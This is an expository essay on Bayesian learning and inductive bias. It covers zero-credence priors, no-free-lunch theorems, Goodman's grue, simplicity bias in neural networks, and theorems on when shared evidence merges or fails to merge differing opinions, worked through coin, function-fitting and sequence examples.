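Most of this dispute concerns single points, and giving a single point zero credence often doesn't harm learning. Someone who spreads credence evenly over a coin's possible heads-rates gives zero to exactly 0.5 but 0.1 to the interval from 0.45 to 0.55. If the coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, their credence in exactly 0.5 is still zero, but their credence in the interval rises to about 0.998.

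Suppose another person assigns zero credence to that whole interval and spreads their credence evenly over the remaining rates. After the same tosses, about nine-tenths of their credence lies within 0.01 of the interval's edges, split equally between rates just below 0.45 and just above 0.55. More tosses push it closer to the edges but never into the interval. So 0.5 is in the support of the even prior but outside the support of the prior with the gap.

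The person with the gap still forecasts the next toss correctly, at 1/2, because the two piles of credence happen to balance, but that balance won't last long. A fair coin might easily land heads 2,540 times in 5,000 tosses. The odds on the upper pile over the lower one would then be more than ten million to one, and the person would forecast heads at about 0.55. With 2,460 heads, the person would be just as sure of a rate near 0.45.

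We can measure how much each prior worsens the forecasts by comparing it with the forecasts of someone who knows that the coin is fair. The last two rows of the table show how many times less probable the actual sequence of tosses is under each prior than under that person's forecasts.

| | Even prior | Prior with a gap from 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in exactly 0.5, at any time | 0 | 0 |
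| Credence in 0.45 to 0.55, before any tosses | 0.10 | 0 |
| Credence in 0.45 to 0.55, after 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.998 | 0 |
| Factor lost after 500 heads in 1,000 | 25 | 15,000 |
| Factor lost after 5,000 heads in 10,000 | 80 | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Under the even prior, the factor grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, so the average loss per toss approaches zero. Under the prior with a gap, it grows exponentially. If the gap extends a distance d on either side of 0.5, the factor is eventually multiplied by about 2.7 every 1/(2d²) tosses. That is every 200 tosses for this gap, but every 50 million if the gap runs only from 0.4999 to 0.5001. A prior of zero on a very narrow interval around the truth can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

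A prior of zero on a single point can still matter when that point is a hypothesis someone wants to test. With half the prior on exactly 0.5 and the rest spread evenly, the 500 heads would have raised the credence in a perfectly fair coin to 0.96. The naturalist's prior of zero on "all swans are white" also made a large difference to forecasts about the next thousand swans.

A prior can't give a positive probability to every possible heads-rate, but it can give one to every fraction. Fractions can be put in a list (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on), so half the prior can be divided among them with each getting a positive share. Spreading the other half evenly from 0 to 1 gives every interval a positive probability. Each irrational rate still gets zero, but credence can close in on any of them as the tosses accumulate.

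## Three points on an unknown function: when a bias helps and when it harms

With a finite list of hypotheses, a learner can give each one a positive prior, so the problem with darts and endless coin tosses does not arise, but the prior can still be useless. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with an unknown function f that assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 a whole number in the same range. The learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

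Most people would guess 0. But suppose we try to avoid bias by giving every possible function the same prior. Each of the 19 inputs can go to any of 19 values, so there are 19¹⁹ functions, about 2 × 10²⁴. The three observations leave 16 inputs free, so 19¹⁶ functions still fit. Requiring f(0) = 0 fixes one more input, which leaves 19¹⁵ functions. The posterior probability that f(0) = 0 is therefore 19¹⁵/19¹⁶, or 1/19, and every other value of f(0) has the same probability.

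The probability was also 1/19 before the observations. The proof works for any number of points and any values, so even after seeing 18 inputs map to themselves, this learner would give the last input only a 1/19 chance of mapping to itself. The onlooker with prior C had the same problem with red and white balls.

### Lines against cubics

A learner who considers only straight lines does much better if the function is a line. Arithmetic in this example wraps around after 18, as hours do on a clock, so 18 + 2 = 1. A line has the form a₁x + a₀, with 19 choices for each coefficient, so there are 361 lines. Two of the three points are enough to rule out every line except f(x) = x, so this learner is certain that f(0) = 0.

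Ebtekar and colleagues then construct a rival:

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the rival fits all three points. At 0 it equals −352, which wraps around to 9. Its expansion begins x³ − 4x², so it belongs to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. That class also has 361 members, and no other member fits the points, so a learner who considers only these cubics is certain that f(0) = 9.

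If we set aside our preference for lines, the two classes are on an equal footing, even though the cubics look like a cheat because Ebtekar and colleagues took the terms x³ − 4x² from the data. The lines predict well and the cubics badly if the truth is f(x) = x, and the reverse holds if the truth is the rival cubic. The usual guarantees of learning theory give no reason to prefer either class. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain that those guarantees depend on how flexible a class is, so a small class made up entirely of complicated functions gets the same guarantees as any other small class.

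Suppose a learner gives the lines a credence of 0.9 and the tailored cubics 0.1, spread evenly within each class. Exactly one of the 361 members of each class fits the three observations, so the observations have probability 1/361 under either class. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the credences stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The learner expects f(0) to be 0 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. Observing f at 0, or at any other new input, will settle which of the two remaining functions is correct, since they agree only at 4, 8 and 11.

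If the learner had given the cubics a prior of zero and the rival was the true function, the first three observations would not have revealed the error. The learner would have been certain of f(x) = x after two points, and the third would have fitted. The observation f(0) = 9 would then have had probability zero, so the learner could not have updated on it by conditionalization.

The three points do count against cubics that were not chosen to fit them. Suppose the learner instead spreads the 0.1 over all 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Nineteen of these pass through any three given points, so the probability of the observations under this larger class is 19/130,321, or 1/6,859. Under the lines it is 1/361, which is 19 times as high, so the odds on the lines rise from 9:1 to 171:1. The larger class can fit any three values, so fitting these is only weak evidence for it. The tailored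 class avoids this reduction in probability only because someone chose it after seeing the data.

### What a bias costs in bits

Logarithmic loss measures how much a bias helps or harms. If a forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, the loss is log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is one bit for a forecast of 1/2, 4.25 bits for a forecast of 1/19, and infinite for a forecast of zero. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so the losses add up to log₂(1/P), where P is the probability that the forecaster's prior gave to the whole sequence.

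Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that limits this loss. Suppose a Bayesian gives some hypothesis a prior weight of w. The Bayesian's probability for any sequence is a weighted sum over all the hypotheses, so it is at least w times the probability that this one hypothesis gives. When we take logarithms, the Bayesian's total loss exceeds the loss of someone who used that hypothesis from the start by at most

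log₂(1/w).

This holds for every sequence of any length, even if an adversary chooses the data. So the point mass on "all swans are white" could make the naturalist's loss at most one bit larger than the loss from the even spread alone, because the even spread kept half the prior.

In the example of the 19 numbers, someone who knows the function loses nothing, so the limit applies to the learner's whole loss. If the prior gives equal weight to 361 lines and the function is one of them, the limit is log₂ 361, or 8.5 bits. The learner loses 4.25 bits on each of the first two points and nothing afterwards. If the prior gives equal weight to all 19¹⁹ functions, the limit is 80.7 bits, because the learner loses 4.25 bits on each of the 19 inputs. The table gives the total loss under several priors once the learner has seen the whole function. Its last column uses a step function that rounds each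 input down to a multiple of ten, giving 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for the rest.

| Prior | Cost if f(x) = x | Cost if the tailored cubic is true | Cost if the step function is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all functions | 80.7 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Even over polynomials up to degree three | 17.0 | 17.0 | infinite |
| Lines only | 8.5 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.9 on lines, 0.1 on tailored cubics | 8.6 | 11.8 | infinite |
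| 0.9 on lines, 0.09 on tailored cubics, 0.01 on all functions | 8.6 | 12.0 | 87.4 |

A small weight adds little to the loss. Even if the learner had given the tailored cubics a weight of one in a million, its loss on the true cubic would have been about 28 bits, far less than the 80.7 bits for the learner without a bias. If the weight is zero, log₂(1/w) has no finite value and there is no limit on the loss, though the loss can still grow slowly, as it did for the even prior on a coin's heads-rate.

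The prior in the last row of the table also has a weakness. Because it spreads 0.01 evenly over all functions, no observation is impossible. But if the step function is true, the third point rules out every line and every tailored cubic, leaving only the even prior, under which the points already seen don't help predict the others. The learner then needs 4.25 bits for each of the remaining 16 inputs. It could have learned the step function only if its prior had given a noticeable share to that function or to a small class containing it. Ebtekar and colleagues use the step function to show that a preference for low-degree polynomials can be disastrous when the true function is one most people would call simple.

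Since prior weights add up to 1, at most 1,024 of the 2 × 10²⁴ functions can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more and so require ten bits or less. The average over all the functions is at least 80.7 bits for any prior, and it equals 80.7 only when the prior weights every function equally. By this measure, every bias harms on average. A bias helps only if the functions it favours are the ones that actually occur.

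### No free lunch

The best-known results of this kind are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. They are stated in terms of wrong guesses instead of bits. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Under any rule, each history produces a different pattern of right and wrong guesses, so each of the eight possible patterns occurs once. Every rule therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three others, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule has an expected error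 rate of 1/2.

The general theorem concerns cases the learner has not seen. If there are two possible labels and all ways of labelling the cases are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error rate of 1/2 on the unseen cases, whatever it does with the training data. For the function on 19 numbers, the expected error rate is 18/19. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, for example, is a standard method that picks the algorithm that does best on data held back from training. In his view, it has no more formal justification than picking the one that does worst.

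Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to treating all labellings as equally probable. As other critics had pointed out, this assumes that the cases seen carry no information about the rest, so unsurprisingly no algorithm can learn. They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who showed that this even prior is a strong assumption for an infinite sequence. Someone who holds it is certain in advance that 0s and 1s will occur equally often in the long run, and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

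Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers a particular algorithm has to show that the world suits it, not that all algorithms perform equally well in practice. He also argued that if we average over all possible priors, as many favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average again assumes an even weighting, now over priors, and that Wolpert has to justify it.

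They are right about this, but a weaker result needs no weighting. For any rule that goes from data alone to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves several such results for learners who see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each digit before it appears. A method succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Each sequence on which it succeeds is fixed by the digits up to the method's last mistake, so those sequences can be put in a list. No list can contain all endless sequences, so every method fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. Reversing all of a method's guesses gives an "evil twin", which succeeds on none of the same sequences. Belot also quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who observed that for every learning machine there is another that can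 learn everything the first can and more.

### Learning from earlier problems

People usually defend a bias by its record, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that this defence itself requires a bias. The defence of lines and other smooth curves, for instance, is that they have fitted many things before, so it seems reasonable to try them first.

Suppose someone has seen the full functions in a hundred problems like the one with 19 numbers, and all of them were lines. If we number the 19¹⁹ possible functions, the series of problems is itself an unknown function from problem number to answer number, so the counting proof applies to it. Among all the series that begin with those hundred lines, each of the 19¹⁹ functions appears equally often as the 101st answer. The hundred lines are therefore evidence that the next function is a line only for a learner whose prior already connects one problem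 with the next.

In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, natural selection does not make creatures better at handling new inputs if the population starts without a bias. The model tests whether evolution is an exception to the need for a bias, since it apparently started with no knowledge and produced creatures that learn well. Each creature in an infinite population has a function fixed by its genes. Every day the environment presents a number x, and a creature survives only if its function maps x to x. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so all the survivors get those right. But if every function was equally common at the start, only 1/19 of the survivors get through the fourth day, the same fraction as on the first.

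In this model, selection does to creatures what conditionalization does to hypotheses, and the founding population is the prior. If 90% of the founders had computed lines and 10% the tailored cubics, 90% of those still alive would survive an input of 0 on the fourth day. If the environment had rewarded the tailored cubic and all the founders had computed lines, that input would have killed every one. (Real populations mutate, and a mutation can bring back a lost variant, which conditionalization cannot do for a hypothesis. The model leaves mutation out.)

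Ebtekar and colleagues think that life began with a bias toward functions that simple circuits can compute, because molecules that rearrange themselves at random form simple circuits more often than complicated ones. If so, evolution got its first bias from chemistry rather than by learning.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem in words in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The green hypothesis corresponds to the line, and the grue hypothesis to the tailored cubic.

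Goodman argued that grue is not an artificial colour just because its definition mentions a date. He also defined "bleen", by swapping green and blue in the definition of grue. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to explain green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so for that person the definition of green would mention a date.

We can do the same with the 19 numbers by defining the adjusted value of an output y as y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). The adjusted value equals the ordinary value at x = 4, 8 and 11. In adjusted values, the rival function becomes "the adjusted value equals x", all 361 tailored cubics become straight lines, and f(x) = x becomes a cubic. A learner who used adjusted values and preferred lines would predict 9 for f(0) as confidently as we predict 0.

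As with the white swans of Raleigh, a Bayesian can prefer green to grue only by giving green a higher prior. Goodman tried to identify which words are suitable for prediction by their record of use in earlier predictions. This describes how people choose, but using it to justify the choice means relying on past problems, and the counting proof applies to those too.

### Justification relative to a model

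Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply to the no-free-lunch theorems by pointing out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model. The user supplies the model, which is a set of hypotheses or a prior. Conditionalization, for example, gives no answer until someone provides a prior. We can then ask whether a method makes good use of the model it receives.

Suppose a method picks, from a class of N hypotheses, the one with the fewest errors on n examples. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the method's expected error rate exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class by at most √(ln N / 2n). With 361 hypotheses and a thousand examples, that is about 0.054. A method that picks the hypothesis with the most errors approaches the error rate of the worst in the class. This is a good reason to prefer the usual method to its opposite, though Wolpert, in interpreting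 his theorem, seemed to deny that there was one.

The bound does not help to choose between the lines and the tailored cubics, because N is 361 for both. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. A user who trusts the model has reason to trust the method's answer. But the trust in the model comes from earlier inductions with their own assumptions, and tracing these back leads to Hume's problem.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume made a logical error. Every induction needs some assumption, but it does not follow that every induction needs the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A botanist who generalizes about a species and an engineer who fits a line to test results rely on different assumptions, and each can give particular reasons for them. This makes the assumptions easier to examine, but the reasons always depend on further assumptions.

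### Are real problems mostly simple?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the bolder claim that real problems are mostly simple and neural networks are biased towards simple answers, so one kind of learner can do well on very different tasks. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that produces the data. Very few strings have a short program, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. A learner that treats all datasets as equally probable is therefore nearly certain that the data have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues prove their own no-free-lunch theorem for this case: with random labels and enough data, very probably no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than chance.

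Real datasets have structure. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets, often to far below their original size. They also took tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, arranged the entries as images, and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks still learned enough for a mathematical guarantee of better-than-chance accuracy on new cases. Even untrained language models with random weights gave higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences than to complicated ones.

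Neural networks also show why a preference for simple functions can replace a restriction to them. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, is restricted to treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. According to *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026), such hard restrictions reduce overfitting but limit what the network can express. Wilson reports that transformers, which lack this restriction, can treat shifted patterns more consistently than convolutional networks do, because small sampling errors spoil the built-in rule. A 2017 experiment, discussed by Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, shows that restriction cannot fully explain why networks predict well. Large networks learned images with random labels almost perfectly, so they can express functions that fit almost any data, yet the same networks predicted well when the labels were real.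 Something must therefore lead them to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others.

Whether this preference helps depends on the task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested it by changing the activation function, the small formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual formula pushes networks towards simple functions. They used a program to search for the best formula for each dataset. For sorting images into categories, the search brought almost no improvement, and when it started from the usual formula, it found a close variant that engineers already use. They then kept the same images but trained networks to predict the category as a number on a scale, which requires learning a different function, one with sharper jumps. The new formulas did clearly better on this task, and more complex functions were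 more accurate. On 16 datasets in table form, new formulas closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees.

These results limit the claim of Goldblum and colleagues but don't refute it, since a function with sharp jumps is still very simple compared with random labels. The claim is well supported as a description of the data people work with, but weaker as an explanation. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn suggest that datasets may have simple patterns partly because of how people collect, sort and label them. Ebtekar and colleagues object that evidence from past datasets cannot justify a bias from scratch, for the same reason that a hundred straight lines could not.

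### Simple in which language?

The other objection is that simplicity depends on the language. Programs that are short in one programming language can be long in another, just as the tailored cubics are lines in adjusted values. Counting adjustable numbers does not solve this problem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn mention the curves sin(αx), which have only one adjustable number, α, but can match any labelling of suitably chosen sets of points, however large. Ebtekar and colleagues generalize the objection to all priors. For any prior, some code gives short descriptions to whatever the prior makes probable, so every prior is a preference for simplicity in some language.

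Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn conclude that the word "simplicity" gives the new explanations of neural networks more authority than they have earned. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function with its accuracy on new data in the way that older theorems connect the size of a class with the gap between its accuracy on old and new data. Wilson relies on a bound that looks like a counterexample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of a function h on new data exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

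√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where P(h) is the prior weight of h. If simple functions have high prior weight, a simple function that fits the data comes with a strong guarantee. But the bound holds for any prior that someone fixes before seeing the data, including one that favours the tailored cubics. It rewards a function for being probable under the chosen prior, and simplicity comes in only through that choice.

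### Methods within reach

Schurz proposed giving up on simplicity in any absolute sense and asking which methods people can actually use. Ebtekar and colleagues develop this idea by calling a method accessible if it is simple or already established, and inaccessible if using it would require, say, knowing next year's sporting results. Forecasters can then aim to do nearly as well as every accessible method and ignore the others.

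The log₂(1/w) limit makes this possible. A forecaster who mixes many methods, giving each a weight of w, loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than any one of them, whatever the data. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the mixture to all computer programs, using a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. In the example of the 19 numbers, a short general rule can select f(x) = x after the single observation f(4) = 4. A rule could select the tailored cubic before all three points were observed only if it already contained information about them.

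This handicap is modest in such a small example. A line takes two coefficients to specify, or 8.5 bits, and a cubic takes four, or 17 bits. A prior based on description length would therefore make f(x) = x 361 times as probable as the tailored cubic. A single observation of f(0) = 9 would overturn those odds.

The argument does not show that f(0) is 0. If the true function is the tailored cubic, the forecaster gets f(0) wrong, though no method within reach would have done much better. Accessibility also depends on who is forecasting, which Ebtekar and colleagues accept. They compare ways of pointing to the text of *Hamlet*: someone with no resources needs the whole play, someone with an internet connection needs a short command, and someone who knows the play needs only its title. Similarly, people who had always written numbers in adjusted values would find the tailored cubic more accessible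 than the line, and would be as entitled to expect 9 as we are to expect 0.

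## Two observers of one sequence: when evidence removes disagreement

In the example of the 19 numbers, observing f(0) settles the disagreement between a learner who expects 0 and one who expects 9, provided that neither has ruled out the other's function. Bayesians let people start from almost any coherent prior, so critics complain that scientific conclusions then depend on personal taste. Bayesians usually answer that differences between priors "wash out" as shared evidence accumulates. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962.

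### A sceptic and an optimist

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates the theorem with a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin tosses. Each one's prior is a uniform distribution over the coin's heads-rate, updated on seven imagined tosses, which are all tails for the sceptic and all heads for the optimist. Their initial probabilities of heads on the next toss are therefore 1/9 and 8/9. After n tosses, these forecasts differ by 7/(n + 9), whatever the results. In a simulated run of 600 tosses with a true heads-rate of 0.65, the final forecasts were about 0.636 and 0.647.

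Blackwell and Dubins compared opinions about the whole future, not only the next toss, using the total variation distance. This is the largest gap between two people's probabilities for any event in the rest of the sequence. It is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if one person is certain of an event that the other gives a probability of zero. In the simulation it fell from 0.99 to 0.23. The remaining disagreement was about the long-run proportion of heads. The optimist gave a probability of about 0.62 that it was above 0.64, and the sceptic gave about 0.38. The distance shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 0.01 would take roughly 340,000 tosses.

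The theorem's main condition, called absolute continuity, is that the optimist gives a positive probability to every event to which the sceptic gives one. The sceptic is then certain that the distance between them will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds the other way round, both are certain of it. For a coin, it is enough that the two priors give zero probability to the same sets of heads-rates, as in the version in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022).

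This works because, under the condition, the ratio of the probabilities that the two people gave to the record so far approaches a positive number. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, the two must give nearly the same probabilities to what comes next, or it would change again. After 600 tosses the optimist had given the record nearly 60 times the sceptic's probability, and for a coin with a heads-rate of 0.65 the ratio tends to (0.65/0.35)⁷, or about 76.

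Strictly, the theorem does not cover this simulated run, because it allows exceptions of probability zero, and both people gave probability zero to a long-run proportion of exactly 0.65. For a coin with a fixed rate, QuantEcon instead relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both posteriors approach the same bell curve around the observed proportion.

Disagreement can also grow before it shrinks, even when nobody distrusts the source of the evidence. In an example from Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019), one person has a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow and another has 0.9, and both think a coin is fair and independent of the weather. Both therefore give 1/2 to the statement "either the coin lands heads and it rains, or it lands tails and stays dry". Once they see the coin land heads, their credences in the statement become 0.1 and 0.9.

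### One mismatched zero

The condition depends only on which events each prior gives probability zero, so the two priors can otherwise differ widely. Credences of 0.01 and 0.99 in the same event satisfy it, but credences of 0 and 0.000001 do not.

The two priors about white swans differ by one such zero, and the same priors can be applied to a coin. One observer spreads credence evenly over the heads-rates. The other puts half the prior on the law that every toss lands heads and spreads the rest evenly over the heads-rates. Both give every finite record a positive probability, and after the first tail, as after the first black swan, their forecasts are identical.

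If the coin keeps landing heads, each head also brings the two observers' forecasts for the next toss closer together. But one observer still gives the law zero credence, while the other's credence in it after n heads is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is also the total variation distance between their forecasts for the whole future, so that distance grows with each head.

The observer with the even spread is certain that a tail will come and that their opinions will merge. The other gives merging a probability of 1/2 and gives the remaining 1/2 to complete polarization, in which the distance between their opinions tends to 1. Nielsen and Rush Stewart prove a general version of this result. They split one person's prior into a part with weight δ, which gives zero to everything the other person gives zero, and a part with weight 1 − δ, which puts all its probability on something the other gives zero.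 If the other person can conditionalize on every finite record that the first thinks possible, the first expects merging with probability δ and polarization with probability 1 − δ. The condition of Blackwell and Dubins is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, which *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) also proves in a slightly different setting.

Nielsen and Stewart see no reason why rational people should assign zero probability to the same possibilities. Over a large enough set of possibilities, every prior assigns zero to some of them, and nothing determines whose zeros everyone should share. John Earman suggested that shared zeros might help to define a scientific community. They reply that agreement within a community would then be true by definition, which would leave open whether real scientists start with the same zeros.

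The theorem also applies when the true process replaces one of the observers. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it this way for a learner who wants to know whether all ravens are black. If the learner's prior gives the true process any positive weight, the learner's forecasts merge with the true probabilities, but this is not guaranteed if the prior is misspecified.

### The nearest wrong answer

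Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but one observer allows only heads-rates of 30% and 50%, with equal weight. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds on 50% over 30% are

(0.5/0.3)⁶⁰ × (0.5/0.7)⁴⁰ ≈ 29 million to one.

The observer is nearly certain, wrongly, that the coin is fair. A second observer, who starts with equal credence in a 30%, 50% and 60% chance of heads, has a credence of 0.88 in the 60% chance after the same tosses. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, that credence is almost 1. The first observer now forecasts heads on the next toss with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.6, and further tosses will not bring the two forecasts together.

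In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk described what happens in general when a prior leaves out the truth. Under fairly mild conditions, belief gathers on whichever permitted hypothesis is nearest to the truth, with nearness measured by relative entropy. If the true heads-rate is q and a hypothesis puts it at p, the relative entropy is

D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

This is the average number of bits per toss that someone loses by forecasting p instead of q. For the 60% coin, the loss is 0.029 bits under the 50% hypothesis and 0.277 bits under the 30% hypothesis. The difference of 0.248 bits per toss adds up to 24.8 bits over 100 tosses, and 2 to the power 24.8 is the 29 million above. Since the lead grows in proportion to the number of tosses, the credence in even a slightly nearer hypothesis eventually approaches 1.

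The nearest hypothesis in this sense may not be the closest number. If a coin lands heads 10% of the time and the observer allows only 1% and 20%, the observer's belief converges on 20%. The relative entropy is 0.053 bits for 20% and 0.208 for 1%, because the 1% hypothesis gives each head such a low probability. If the coin is fair and the observer allows only 45% and 55%, the two are equally near, and the observer swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

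The first observer's forecast for the 60% coin improved from 0.4 to 0.5. But the learner who allowed only 0.3 and 0.6 for a fair coin ended with worse forecasts than at the start, because the initial mixture of the two rates was closer to the truth than either rate alone. Berk's result is about individual hypotheses, so it does not imply that forecasts improve.

Conditionalization does not show the first observer that anything is wrong. A separate check would, because 600 heads in 1,000 tosses is more than six standard deviations above the 500 expected from a fair coin. But the observer would then have to add a hypothesis to the list, which conditionalization cannot do.

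### Certain by one's own prior

A natural remedy is to leave out nothing, and a theorem of Joseph Doob's seems to promise that this works. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, state it for endless sequences of tosses. Take any hypothesis H that the complete sequence would settle, and suppose an observer conditionalizes on each toss. Then

P(the credence in H tends to 1 if H is true, and to 0 if H is false) = 1.

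The P in this formula is the observer's own prior, which limits what the theorem guarantees. The observer who allowed only 30% and 50% meets all the theorem's conditions and is certain that they will find the coin's true rate. But the sequences that a 60% coin produces are among the theorem's exceptions, because that observer's prior gives them a total probability of zero.

An observer who spreads credence evenly over every possible heads-rate can still go wrong, because they are certain from the start that the proportion of heads will settle to some limit. Suppose heads and tails come in alternating blocks, each ten times as long as everything before it. The proportion of heads then swings between above 90% and below 10% forever, while the observer's credence that it will settle remains 1. Gong and colleagues call a sequence deceptive if it leads an observer to be certain of something false.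 They stress that the observer cannot distinguish this certainty from justified certainty.

Earman complained of the "narcissistic character" of such theorems. The philosopher Clark Glymour likewise pointed out that the theorems prove only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will. Nielsen worked out the condition for an observer's credences to settle down on a sequence without the qualifier "with probability 1". The prior probability of the total evidence must never fall below some fixed positive number. Tosses of a coin that the observer knows to be fair violate this condition, because each toss halves the probability of the record.

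### Priors that rule out no region and still fail

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes a theorem that David Freedman proved in 1963 about repeated independent trials with finitely many possible outcomes, such as rolls of a die. With probability 1, beliefs converge to the true chances exactly when those chances are in the support of the prior. This is more reassuring than Doob's theorem because the probability is calculated from the true chances, not from the prior.

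Freedman also found that the theorem fails if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. The unknown is then an infinite list of probabilities, so it has infinitely many dimensions. He proved that for any two such lists, there is a prior that has the first in its support but makes the observer's beliefs converge on the second when the first is true.

A simplified version of his construction goes as follows. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, writes down how many tosses that took, and starts again. The number k has a true chance of 1/2ᵏ, and the average is 2. An observer sees only the numbers and has this prior:

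1. Half the prior goes to a single wrong hypothesis, that the coin has a heads-rate of 1/4. The average number would then be 4.
2. The other half goes to "truncated" hypotheses. Each sets a largest possible number and gives every number up to it a chance that is a fraction. These hypotheses form a list, so each can have a positive share.
3. A region of hypotheses restricts only finitely many chances, each to within some margin, so every region contains a truncated hypothesis. The prior therefore rules out no region, however small, including those around the truth.
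4. The shares fall extremely fast. For every m above 1, the hypotheses that allow numbers as high as m have a combined share of less than one in 2^(4ᵐ).

A truncated hypothesis is ruled out as soon as a number above its limit appears. After a thousand numbers the largest is usually around 10, and the hypotheses that allow a 10 started with a combined prior probability of less than one in 2 to the power 1,048,576. That puts them over a million bits behind the wrong hypothesis, which says the average is 4. The wrong hypothesis fits the data worse than the truth does, but only by 0.415 bits per number, or about 415 bits so far. The observer is therefore almost certain that the average is 4, even though the thousand numbers average about 2. More data make this worse, because the combined prior probability of the surviving truncated hypotheses shrinks faster than the wrong hypothesis falls behind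 in fit.

If the observer had given the true list of chances a prior probability of one in a billion, that list would have become as probable as the wrong hypothesis after about 70 numbers. Even without that, the observer would have found the truth if the prior probabilities of truncated copies of the true list had only halved with each increase in m. The prior failed because it assigned too little probability to the hypotheses near the truth, although it assigned some to every region around the truth.

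Persi Diaconis and Freedman published a less contrived example in 1986. Someone measures a quantity many times, with errors that follow an unknown distribution symmetric around zero. The observer's prior for that distribution is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, centred on the Cauchy curve (a bell-like curve with very heavy tails). This prior also rules out no region of symmetric distributions. But a Dirichlet process treats every error of a new size as a fresh draw from the Cauchy curve, and precise measurements almost never repeat. The observer therefore reasons nearly as if the errors were known to follow the Cauchy curve.

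Suppose the errors fall close to +3 or −3, equally often, in units of the curve's half-width. The Cauchy curves that fit best are then centred about 2.83 above and below the true value. Berk's result suggests that belief will concentrate near one of these two wrong values at a time and keep switching between them as measurements accumulate, although the plain average of the measurements would approach the true value.

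### Does the sequence encode a rational number?

Belot's own example doesn't involve chances. An observer sees the digits of an endless binary sequence one at a time and has to judge whether the sequence is the expansion of a rational number, which means that it eventually repeats. Any finite string of digits can begin either a rational or an irrational expansion. The observer succeeds if their credence that the number is rational eventually stays at or above 1/2 when it is rational, and eventually stays below 1/2 when it is irrational.

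Belot calls a prior open-minded if, after any finite record, further digits could still bring the credence to either side of 1/2. One such prior gives half its weight to fair-coin tossing and divides the other half among a list of all the rational sequences, with 9/10 of that half on the first, 9/100 on the second, and so on. Suppose the first sequence on the list is all zeros.

Ten zeros in a row raise the credence in "rational" above 0.99. Suppose each further digit contradicts whichever surviving rational sequence has the largest share. Each of these digits removes at least nine-tenths of the weight on rational sequences but only half of the weight on coin-tossing, so five are enough to bring the credence below 1/2. If the digits then follow a surviving rational sequence, the credence eventually passes 1/2 again. If these two steps alternate forever, the observer never stops changing sides.

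Belot argues that such sequences are typical in the following sense. Two players take turns adding a block of digits to a sequence, and a property is typical if the second player can force the finished sequence to have it, whatever the first player does. The second player can always make an open-minded observer change their mind endlessly. Freedman showed in 1965 that, by the same standard, typical priors over infinite lists of chances rule out no region and still fail for typical lists.

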